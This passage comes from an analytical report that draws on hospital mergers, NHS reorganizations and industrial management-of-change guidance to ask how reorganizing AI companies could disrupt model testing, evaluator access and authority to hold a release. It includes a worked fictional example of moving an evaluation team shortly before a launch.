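| Malek and colleagues | Diabetes projects that changed owners and those that never did | Companies choose which projects to sell |
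| Ornaghi and Cassi | Inventors at acquired companies with similar inventors elsewhere | Some may have left before the deal |

### Research output and safety decisions

A fall in patents does not mean a company has become less careful. Most drug projects fail, so stopping one is often the right decision. If a merged company abandoned weak drugs sooner, its output would look worse in these studies even though its judgment had improved. A company could also file as many patents as before after losing the people best at recognizing a dangerous side effect.

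The studies provide more evidence about lost knowledge and interrupted projects than about decisions to release a product. An inventor who leaves takes some knowledge that isn't in her patents, just as an AI evaluator may be the only person who knows why a test score is misleading. The results for diabetes projects are also relevant to what happens to unfinished work. But data on patents, research budgets and careers cannot show whether a merged company took longer to notice side effects than before, or whether its safety staff found it harder to stop a trial.

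Even after a merger, drug companies in the United States must complete clinical trials and get the Food and Drug Administration's approval before they can sell a new drug. If a company loses its best toxicologist, the regulator may still raise the concerns she would have raised. AI companies generally decide for themselves what to release, so losing an experienced evaluator could more directly affect what reaches the public.

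## Does repeated reorganization make health care less safe?

Hospital mergers often disappoint, but little evidence suggests that a single merger makes patients more likely to die. The case against repeated reorganization rests on weaker evidence, mainly a public inquiry into one English hospital and surveys of tired staff. One large reorganization, the centralization of stroke care in London in 2010, appears to have saved lives.

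### Eighteen months behind schedule

Most hospitals in England belong to National Health Service (NHS) trusts, public bodies that each run one or more hospitals or other services. *Process and impact of mergers of NHS trusts* (Fulop, Protopsaltis and colleagues, 2002) examined nine mergers in London from 1998 and 1999. It covered four of the merged trusts in more depth, using interviews with 96 people, about a third of them from outside the trusts. Two years after the mergers, planned improvements to services were at least 18 months late.

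The delay arose mostly because the trusts were slow to appoint middle managers, though money and computer problems added to it (Protopsaltis, Fulop and colleagues, 2003, *All Pain and No Gain?*). In one trust, some outlying services had too little management for months and could not take part in local planning. In another, the pathology, emergency and maternity departments of two former hospital trusts still worked quite independently of each other. People involved in each of the four mergers said that senior managers had at some point lost control of the trust's direction and daily operations.

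Naomi Fulop told the *Health Service Journal* (2002) that some developments were two and a half years late by the third year. *Changing organisations*, by Fulop, Protopsaltis and colleagues, adds that staff who saw the merger as a takeover were less willing to adopt good practice from the other side.

These delays alone are not evidence of harm, because a late improvement leaves patients with the old service, which may be safe. The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of delay. Patients' representatives told Protopsaltis and colleagues that some services had neglected clinical standards, that complaints were mounting, and that waiting times had grown at the merged hospital trust. The researchers had no comparison group for these claims, but they did compare management costs with those of unmerged trusts. They estimated an average saving of £179,000 in the first year and £347,000 in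 the second, against a target of at least £500,000.

The mental health trust suffered the least disruption to its services. It had finished handing management of those services to individual London boroughs before the merger, so the managers already knew their jobs. An AI company could copy this by appointing the leaders of its testing teams before it announces a merger, instead of naming the top executives first.

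### What happened to patients

*Can governments do it better?* (Gaynor, Laudicella and Propper, 2012) examined a much larger wave of mergers, which the British government arranged after 1997. About half of England's 223 general hospitals had merged by 2006. Troubled hospitals are more likely to merge, which creates the same selection problem as in studies of drug companies. Politics partly solved this problem, because politicians in closely contested constituencies had a reason to fight the loss of a local hospital. Of two similar hospitals, one might therefore merge and the other stay separate for reasons unrelated to their care. Gaynor and colleagues compared each merged hospital with three similar ones elsewhere that never merged.

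*Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) compared 246 US hospitals that changed owners between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 that did not. It used a difference-in-differences analysis of data from Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people.

| Measure | English mergers, up to four years later | U.S. acquisitions, three years later |
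|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Stroke deaths about 7% higher in year two and 6% in year three; no lasting change for heart attacks or broken hips | No detectable change |
| Readmissions | Higher after strokes, but the rise began before the merger | No detectable change |
| Waiting | Share of patients waiting over 180 days up by 3.2 percentage points in year four | Not studied |
| Patients' ratings | Not studied | Down, like a fall from the 50th to the 41st percentile |
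| Finances | Nearly £3 million worse by year four | Not studied |

The rise in stroke deaths is the most worrying number in the table, but it is uncertain. Gaynor and colleagues examined ten measures of quality over several years, so a few bad results could appear by chance, and their sample had only about 40 merged hospitals. By the fourth year they could no longer distinguish the rise from zero. But merged hospitals were not treating a larger share of elderly patients, so an older patient population is less likely to explain the rise.

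Waiting times probably rose because the mergers removed capacity. Four years after merging, hospitals had about 11% fewer beds and staff than expected without the merger. Where there were few other hospitals nearby, the mergers cut less capacity, and long waits hardly rose. That comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that patients waited longer because there were fewer beds rather than because reorganizing distracted managers. The two causes are easy to confuse at AI companies too, since Meta's 2025 reorganization also came with job cuts.

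The U.S. study found no detectable change in deaths, but its results are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.20 percentage points in the death rate to a rise of 0.14 points. An average acquired hospital had about 3,000 Medicare admissions a year, so the upper limit would mean about four extra deaths annually. Beaulieu and colleagues can therefore rule out a large increase in deaths but not a small one. They also found that most of the fall in patients' ratings came from hospitals whose new owners had poor ratings themselves. Acquired hospitals improved on routine measures of good treatment, but almost all of the improvement came before they changed hands, so it can't be attributed to the new owners.

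### How a merger could harm a patient

Susan Haas, an obstetrician, and Atul Gawande, a surgeon, asked clinicians how a merger might harm patients. CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, paid for the work after some surgical chiefs worried about taking on surgeons whose methods they did not know. In *The risks to patient safety from health system expansions*, Haas, Gawande and Reynolds (2018) identify three main routes to harm.

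New patient populations are the easiest to overlook. A hospital that opens a service for people with drug addiction may train the staff there, but those patients will also turn up in surgery or maternity, where nurses may not recognize withdrawal symptoms. Healthcare Purchasing News' *The risks to patient safety from health system expansions* (2018), which summarizes the article, says a rise in referrals may also bring many patients who don't speak English to a hospital with few interpreters.

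Unfamiliar equipment and procedures are a more obvious danger. Merged hospitals save money by buying the same supplies and using the same list of approved drugs. A doctor who has prescribed one drug for years must find the substitute and work out the right dose. Tasks that used to be automatic now take time and attention away from the patient, and errors become more likely unless managers lighten the schedule while staff learn.

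The third route, clinicians working in new settings, was the most common. Large hospitals often send doctors to work part-time at smaller ones with little or no introduction. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Susan Haas, MD, MSc* (2019), Haas gives an example from her time as a department head. Under CRICO's guideline, no doctor should look after more than three women in active labor at once, and the other hospital had assured her that it followed this rule. On a second day on call there, the doctor she had sent delivered 11 babies alone in 24 hours. A backup doctor's name was on the wall, but the custom there was not to call.

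The rule, the backup and the assurance all existed, and comparing the two hospitals' documents would have revealed no problem. Two AI laboratories could likewise merge with identical rules for halting a test, even though staff at one had never been expected to use them.

Haas and her colleagues drew on more than 70 interviews, which can show how harm might happen but not how often. Haas told the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, that the usual quality measures "don't capture the impact of affiliations". If she is right, the large studies could miss real harm, though nobody would know how much. For example, the death rate doesn't change when a pharmacist catches a wrong dose, or when nobody catches it and the patient spends two more days in the hospital.

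### Mid Staffordshire and the authorities that forgot

The evidence above concerns hospitals that merged once. The best-known English case of repeated reorganization is the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital in Stafford. A public inquiry led by the lawyer Robert Francis found that "conditions of appalling care were able to flourish" there between 2005 and 2008, as quoted in the editorial *all changed, changed utterly*.

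According to the prime minister's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust (Inquiry)* (2013), the inquiry mostly blamed the trust's board, which did not listen to patients or staff. But two outside bodies should also have noticed the problems. The primary care trust, which bought care for local people, assumed that others were checking the quality of that care and collected little information itself. The strategic health authority, which supervised the area's trusts, was too remote from patients to notice the signs of danger.

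Neither the primary care trusts nor the strategic health authorities had existed for long. After announcing changes in 2001, the government created 303 primary care trusts within a year and replaced 100 health authorities with 28 strategic ones, according to Pulse's *What went wrong with commissioning in Mid Staffs?*. In 2005 it announced that it would cut the number of primary care trusts to 152. An official who had learned which hospitals needed watching might have changed jobs twice in five years.

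The inquiry's report, published by the UK government (2013), records that the trust gained a three-star rating in 2003 and lost it in 2004. Despite this warning, it later became a foundation trust, a status that gives a hospital more independence, after three national and regional bodies had examined it. The Health Foundation, a British charity, notes that this happened shortly before another regulator began a special investigation because of unresolved concerns about death rates.

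The inquiry concluded that the authorities had not dealt adequately with "the loss of corporate memory from major reorganisations". According to a summary for Oxfordshire County Council, primary care trusts and health authorities also lost focus on patients' care while they were reorganizing. This is the clearest official finding that repeated reorganization weakened supervision of a dangerous hospital.

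Lost memory better explains the outside authorities' slow response than the bad care itself. Every part of England went through the same national changes, and most hospitals did not fail as Stafford did. The trust's board had also largely replaced an earlier one that had caused concern, so a reorganization meant to fix problems had failed. The AI equivalent of the outside authorities would be a review body whose members had all joined since the last serious warning.

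Such national reorganizations are hard to study because they leave no comparison group. The unmerged hospitals in Gaynor and colleagues' study also went through the 2001 reforms, so comparing them with the merged hospitals would not show any harm the reforms did everywhere. Mergers in Norway are hard to study for a similar reason. *The effect of hospital mergers on long-term sickness absence among hospital employees* reports that more than 90% of the country's public hospitals merged at least once between 2000 and 2010.

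### What repeated change does to staff

Jan Wynen, Koen Verhoest and Bjorn Kleizen avoid part of this difficulty by counting how often governments have merged, split or otherwise restructured particular public bodies. *More Reforms, Less Innovation?* (2017) linked frequent restructuring to a weaker culture of innovation, and suggested that people who feel threatened by constant change fall back on familiar routines. *Just Keep Silent* (2020), which they wrote with two colleagues, connected successive reforms with "defensive silence", or keeping quiet about a problem for fear of the consequences.

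Silence is the more important result for safety, because a review depends on people reporting what they find. Still, these studies cover public bodies in general and rely largely on surveys of employees and managers. A government may also restructure a body repeatedly because the body already works badly. Meta's split, merger and job cuts between May and October 2025 are the kind of sequence linked to silence in this research, but nobody has measured whether people there became less likely to speak up.

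In 2011, Bernerth, Walker and Harris published a questionnaire that measures change fatigue, the exhaustion or withdrawal that can follow repeated reorganizations. Its six statements cover, for example, whether the organization makes too many changes and whether the employee would like some stability before the next one. A higher score means more fatigue.

Kim McMillan and Amélie Perron argued in 2013 that managers easily miss fatigue among nurses because they expect unhappy staff to resist. A tired nurse goes along with a new procedure instead of arguing against it as a resistant nurse would. She stops caring whether it works, and managers may take her silence for agreement.

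Brown, Wey and Foland (2018) surveyed hospital nurses in the United States and found that those with more change fatigue were less satisfied with their jobs. The nurses answered both sets of questions at about the same time, so the connection could run either way. Someone who dislikes her job may find every change tiresome. The survey did not follow the nurses' patients. To show that change fatigue endangers patients, researchers would have to measure it before and after a reorganization and compare the scores with records of infections, medication errors or deaths on the same wards. Change fatigue is good evidence about the mood of staff, but until somebody does such a study on a large scale, it is only a plausible explanation for harm to patients.

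HSJ (2002) reported a warning from the Commission for Health Improvement, which then inspected the NHS, that mergers were distracting managers from the quality of care. Two trusts formed by controversial mergers had received no stars in the official ratings. Two trusts are weak evidence, and inspectors may remember the bad mergers best, but their warning relies less on questionnaires because they had seen the hospitals themselves.

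### Stroke care in London

In 2010, London centralized its stroke care. About 30 hospitals had been admitting stroke patients, and many could not offer a quick brain scan or a specialist at night. After the change, ambulances took anyone with a suspected stroke to one of eight specialized units open day and night. Once the most dangerous days were over, patients went home or moved to a unit nearer home.

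Morris, Hunter and colleagues (2014) compared the results with those in other English cities. Deaths within 90 days of admission fell by 1.1 percentage points more in London than elsewhere, an estimated 168 fewer deaths in 21 months. Patients also spent less time in the hospital. The lower end of the estimate was 0.1 percentage points, so the benefit could have been much smaller.

Manchester centralized its stroke care at about the same time, but its specialized units took only patients who arrived within four hours of their first symptoms. Hospital stays became shorter there too, but deaths fell no faster than in the rest of the country. Centralizing alone was therefore not enough to make deaths fall faster, and the design of the new system seems to have mattered.

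In 2016, Naomi Fulop, who had led the study of London's trust mergers, and her colleagues published a comparison of the two cities' changes to stroke care. They found that London's units had to meet clinical standards before opening and keep meeting them to receive extra payments. The whole city switched to the new system on a set date, and people with the time and authority to help worked with struggling hospitals. Manchester's changes happened in stages and depended more on voluntary agreement.

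London's approach differed even more from the earlier mergers, in which the trusts merged their boards first and worked out what to do with the emergency and maternity departments afterwards. London started with a medical problem, decided how each patient should move through the system, and largely left the hospitals' management alone. An AI company that followed this example would decide who has to test a model and what must be ready before the test begins, and only then draw the organization chart.

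London's results don't show that careful planning would make every reorganization safe. The new units came with extra money and staff, which might have saved some lives even without centralization. Stroke care also suits this approach unusually well, because specialists can help most in the first hours and deaths are easy to count.

### The abolition of NHS England

The Mid Staffordshire report came out in February 2013. Less than two months later, the government abolished every primary care trust and strategic health authority under a law it had already passed. A new national body, NHS England, took over much of their work. NHS England later absorbed several other national bodies, including the successor to the regulator that had approved Stafford's foundation status.

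In March 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that the government would abolish NHS England and move its work into the health department. It wanted to end duplication and return control to ministers. At the same time, it told the local boards that plan and pay for care to halve their running costs. In May, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticized the lack of a clear plan for the changes.

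Abolishing the national body removes an extra layer, which might make it easier to say who is responsible for a failing hospital. But the national body and the local boards were both due to lose many staff at once, so officials who remember an old warning may leave in the same year as those who could have passed it on. It is too early to know how the abolition will affect patients. In the English merger study, the clearest rise in waiting times came in the fourth year, and this time there will be no unreformed part of England for comparison.

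### Is "hazard" the right word?

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is anything that could cause harm, from a risk, which also depends on how likely the harm is. Hospital reorganizations are a hazard, because clinicians have described plausible ways they could hurt patients, and Stafford shows what can happen when supervisors lose track of an old warning. The evidence doesn't support calling them a large risk to the average patient. If hospital mergers commonly killed people, the American study would probably have found it.

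Averages from health care are less reassuring for AI companies, where a single decision can affect every user. A hospital treats thousands of patients separately, and a nurse or pharmacist can often correct a mistake before it affects more than one of them. An AI company that overlooks a dangerous ability may release it to millions of users on the same day. Delays also matter more at an AI company. Patients can still use the old ward while a maternity plan is late, but a late safety test doesn't protect users if the model launches on schedule.

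## How can a company check a reorganization before carrying it out?

Before it reorganizes, a company can list the safety duties the change will affect, trace each duty from its old owner to its new one, and close the most serious gaps. This is the core of management of organizational change, a procedure that assesses the safety effects of a reorganization before, during and after it. HSE and the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry group, have published guidance on it. Engineers and accident investigators have good reasons to recommend the procedure, but it is hard to prove that it prevents accidents. Some managers still carry it out only after the change.

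### Describing the change and the duties it affects

A company can overlook a reorganization because it has a harmless name. Managers may describe a change as relocating a facility when it also separates technicians from their colleagues, according to the Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020), a guide for energy companies. At an AI company, a "new reporting line" for evaluators could also end their access to unreleased models. The description of a proposed change should therefore state who will manage whom, who will move, and what each person will start or stop doing. CCPS's *Guidelines for managing process safety risks during organizational change* (2013) has chapters on working conditions, personnel, tasks, hierarchy and policy, and a transfer of evaluators could change all of these.

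The description should also give the reason for the change. Companies sometimes choose a solution before deciding what problem they want to solve, according to the British nuclear industry's guide, the Nuclear Institute's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025). A laboratory that wants its evaluators and policy staff to talk more might need only a weekly meeting.

The company then decides how thorough the check should be. The Energy Institute counts moving specialists away from an operating site as a "significant" change, which calls for a written assessment, a peer review and a director's approval. A change in operating procedures may need only a checklist. Companies should also assess small changes together, because several may affect the same few people in the same month.

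The next step is to list people's duties. HSE wants the list to include work outside their main daily jobs, such as paperwork and emergency roles, along with the skills and hours each task takes. Staff and contractors should help write it, because they know how the work is done. A contributor to CCPS's *Reflections of Global Process Safety Leaders* recommends an "activity map," an open discussion of people's responsibilities before the change and the risks the change might introduce. The group then repeats the discussion for the new structure. A discussion can bring up duties that the person writing a checklist didn't think of.

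The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects nuclear companies to keep a "nuclear baseline", which should list every post or role that could affect nuclear safety, directly or indirectly. This gives them a starting point for checking each reorganization. An AI company could keep a similar list of everyone who tests models, controls access to them or can stop a release. It would also have to update the list between reorganizations. The Health and Safety Executive's *Why is organisational change an issue?* warns that even an apparently static organization changes, for example as its staff grow older.

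### Tracing each duty to its new owner

The company then lists each duty with its old and new owners. Duties with no new owner are the easiest gaps to find, but it is harder to see when a new owner lacks the skill, time, access or authority to do the work.

HSE recommends adding up each person's workload and looking for tasks that might need doing at the same time. An evaluator may have enough hours in a week to run a biological test and answer an urgent report of misuse, but she can't do both on the same afternoon. Someone who takes over a duty may also need training, and colleagues then have to cover for both the trainee and the trainer.

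HSE's second method is to test the new structure against emergencies. Suppose a customer reports on a Saturday night that a model has given someone usable instructions for making a toxin. Staff would work through who receives the report, who judges whether it is serious, and who can restrict the model. They may find that nobody in the new team has permission to change the model's settings, even though the table of owners looked complete.

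Some gaps in expertise take years to cause trouble. The Energy Institute describes a company that cuts its specialist engineers and notices the missing expertise two years later, when an unusual problem arises. A manager who demands early proof of harm will dismiss such a risk. A laboratory could similarly lose its only toxin specialist and notice no difference until a model does unexpectedly well in that subject.

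### Getting safely from the old structure to the new one

Moving to a new structure can be dangerous even when the structure itself is good. HSE therefore asks companies to assess the transition separately, and to plan for extra work during it even if they intend to cut staff. Typical mistakes are merging two posts before training the person who will hold both, or removing a layer of supervisors before their staff can work without them.

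The company sets conditions that it must meet before each stage of the reorganization begins, and somebody checks at "hold points" that it has met them. The Nuclear Institute separates actions that must come before the change from those that can follow it. It also describes "shadow working" periods, in which staff try out the new arrangement before it takes full effect.

Each condition needs evidence that someone can check. A sample form in the Nuclear Institute's guide lists the risk that staff will not understand the advantages of the change. The form's evidence that managers have dealt with this risk is "Meetings in diaries, feedback recorded and acted upon". A diary entry shows only that somebody planned a meeting. If an AI company's condition is that evaluators keep their access to a model, the evidence should be a test they have completed through their new accounts.

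The company should start measuring before the change so that it has something to compare the results with. HSE suggests tracking overtime and maintenance backlogs. An AI company could track overdue tests and how many hours it takes to respond to an incident.

The check ends with a review, which nuclear companies usually hold within six months. They may ask the people affected, in surveys or interviews, whether their new roles are clear and how their workload has changed. Without a review, managers may base the next reorganization on one that failed. ONR also wants companies to consider in advance how they could reverse a change, which is easier while the old team's members are still at the company.

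### A fictional move five weeks before a release

Suppose a laboratory plans to release a model in five weeks. Its chief operating officer wants to move the evaluation team from the research division to the policy division this week. The plan also abolishes the post of safety director in research, because the director would no longer have a team to manage. An assessor and several evaluators trace six duties:

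| Duty | Old owner | New owner | Gap found | Condition for proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running biological-risk tests | Four evaluators in research | The same four, in policy | 480 hours of testing left, but only 440 hours available | Before the release: the evaluators finish every planned test |
| Judging whether the model crosses a threshold | Head of evaluation | Head of policy | New owner has never interpreted such results | Before the release: the head of evaluation makes this judgment once more |
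| Access to unreleased models | Research computing staff, who give it to everyone in research | The same staff, on request | Evaluators' accounts expire on moving day | Before the move: the evaluators complete a test through new accounts |
| Authority to hold the release | Safety director | Nobody | The plan abolishes the post without naming a successor | Before the move: the chief executive names a successor in writing, and the launch team confirms it |
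| Incident response | Evaluators and research engineers, who take turns on call | Policy division | In a drill, a night alert reached nobody | Before the move: a second drill reaches someone who can restrict a model |
| Publishing the model card | Evaluation team | Policy division's communications staff | Nobody has to check the test results in the final text | Before the release: evaluators approve the results, and a named person agrees to publish the card on launch day |

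The laboratory should delay the move until someone has the authority to hold the release. Otherwise, evaluators could find a serious danger and nobody could postpone the launch. With any of the other gaps, someone could still postpone it while the laboratory fixed the problem. The chief executive could close the authority gap in a day if a suitable successor is available. The access and incident gaps should also delay the move, but they may take longer to fix.

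The transition causes the entire shortage of testing time. Four evaluators who each have 30 working hours a week for tests have 600 hours in five weeks, and they need 480. If meetings and courses in the new division take eight hours a week from each of them, they have 440. If they also lose access for a week, they lose another 88 hours and are 128 hours short, which is about a week and a half at the slower pace. The company should then delay the release until they finish, because keeping the launch date would mean dropping tests.

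Moving the team after the launch would be simpler. Customers may be expecting the model on its release date, whereas the move probably has no deadline except the one the chief operating officer chose. This doesn't work for a laboratory that releases something every few weeks, because the next set of tests will already have begun. Such a laboratory could change the evaluators' reporting line first and leave their accounts, on-call duties and workload unchanged until the new arrangements have passed their tests.

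### Who should approve the change

The sponsor of a reorganization is the executive who proposes it and pushes it through, in this case the chief operating officer. (HSE instead uses "sponsor" to mean a senior manager who champions safety during the change.) The sponsor should supply the plan and answer questions about it, but someone else should approve it.

Sponsors find it hard to judge their own plans. The Energy Institute describes how managers who have spent months on a plan come to feel that so much effort must have produced the right answer. A group that has agreed on a plan may treat criticism as an attack by outsiders. Accepting an assessor's conditions may also mean breaking a promise the sponsor made to the chief executive about dates or savings.

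The heads of the two divisions are also poor choices to decide whether the reorganization goes ahead. The head of policy would gain a team, and the head of research would no longer have evaluators in the division who could object to its models. A safety committee of the board would be a better choice, as would an executive from outside both divisions with the authority to refuse the chief operating officer. If the chief executive sponsors the reorganization, only the board is senior enough to decide.

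Whoever approves the change needs advice from an independent assessor who understands model testing. ONR warns against assuming that senior staff are competent to manage organizational changes just because they are senior. It also expects formal approval to depend on confirmation that preparations are complete. In the example, the committee could approve the plan on Monday but hold the move until it had seen the chief executive's letter, the completed test and the result of the second drill.

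The Nuclear Institute lets sponsors approve changes with a minor effect on safety, after an independent review. This saves time, but it gives sponsors a reason to call a change minor, so its guide calls for an independent, qualified person to confirm the category first.

### Do such checks work?

The evidence for these procedures comes largely from accidents in which companies did not use them properly. In 1998, an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers. The company had moved all the plant's engineers to Melbourne and cut its supervisors and associated staff from 25 to 17, without assessing the risks of either change. The official inquiry, quoted by the Energy Institute, concluded that an assessment "may have exposed" weaknesses in operators' knowledge, training and communications, but found the link between the missing assessment and the accident hard to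 evaluate.

The inquiry was right to be cautious. An assessor at Longford would have had to identify these weaknesses without knowing which would matter, and managers would then have had to act on them. BP's workload review at Texas City failed at that second step. A procedure that finds a gap without closing it may even do harm, because executives will believe they have dealt with the risk.

Some evidence supports individual parts of the procedure. The form that helped doctors hand over more complete records served much the same purpose as a list of duties, so a list would probably also help a company find duties that no longer have an owner. This does not show that a list would prevent an accident.

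The nuclear industry's experience suggests that even a binding rule doesn't ensure that companies assess a reorganization before carrying it out. The Nuclear Institute reports that companies still do many assessments afterward, because senior managers don't understand why the process matters or their part in it. This happens even though a regulator can halt a reorganization. An AI company adopting the procedure voluntarily would probably find it even harder to make its executives wait.

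Some AI companies already have parts of such a procedure. Signatories of the EU's code of practice have to define responsibilities, which would help an assessor fill in the column of old owners. Either of OpenAI's two safety reviews would be a natural hold point. But neither the code's requirement nor OpenAI's reviews cover the reorganization itself.

### Cost, paperwork, secrecy and speed

The delay caused by a check is probably a bigger burden than the working hours. A few people could trace six duties in an afternoon, but the conditions they set might delay the move by weeks, which is hard to justify for a change that has little to do with safety. The Nuclear Institute notes that nuclear sites make so many minor changes that keeping these away from committees saves a lot of work. AI companies could likewise limit the full procedure to changes that affect who tests models, who has access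 to them or who can hold a release.

A more serious objection is that assessments can become paperwork that changes nothing. The Nimrod's safety case was long and still missed the danger. Managers can complete the forms after they have settled everything, or choose conditions they have already met. An outsider could check for this by asking how often an assessment has changed a plan or delayed a move. If none has done so in 50 reorganizations, the company probably treats the assessment as a formality. The Nuclear Institute also suggests counting the assessments that companies finish only after a change has begun.

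Secrecy conflicts with the method. Executives may have to keep a planned merger from most of their staff until the announcement, but the staff know which duties it will disrupt. The Energy Institute also warns that early consultation can demoralize the people most affected and lead them to resign, so a laboratory could lose its best virologist over a plan it later abandons.

A company can solve part of this problem. The Nuclear Institute advises restricting access to the documents where necessary while managers develop a change. If the company already had an up-to-date list of duties, a small group bound to secrecy could trace most of them. The company could then announce the merger but leave testing, access and release authority unchanged until staff had checked the group's work. Secrecy before the announcement is a good reason to consult fewer people at first, but not to change everything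 that day.

AI companies may also say that they change too fast for these checks. The Nuclear Institute recommends challenging unrealistic deadlines, though it accepts that a slow reorganization can put staff under stress too. ONR recognizes that a company building its first nuclear site will keep changing and may not get its organization right the first time. It wants the procedure to be flexible enough not to hold such a company back. But some companies may change too often to learn from a review. At Meta, a review six months after the May 2025 split would have come in November, when the structure it was meant to examine no longer existed.

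Some changes can't wait for an assessment. A safety director may resign with a few days' notice, or a company may need to remove a manager who has been hiding test results. ONR allows for temporary changes with a fixed duration and a plan for ending them. A laboratory could appoint a deputy for four weeks, with full authority to hold a release, and use that time to assess the permanent arrangement.
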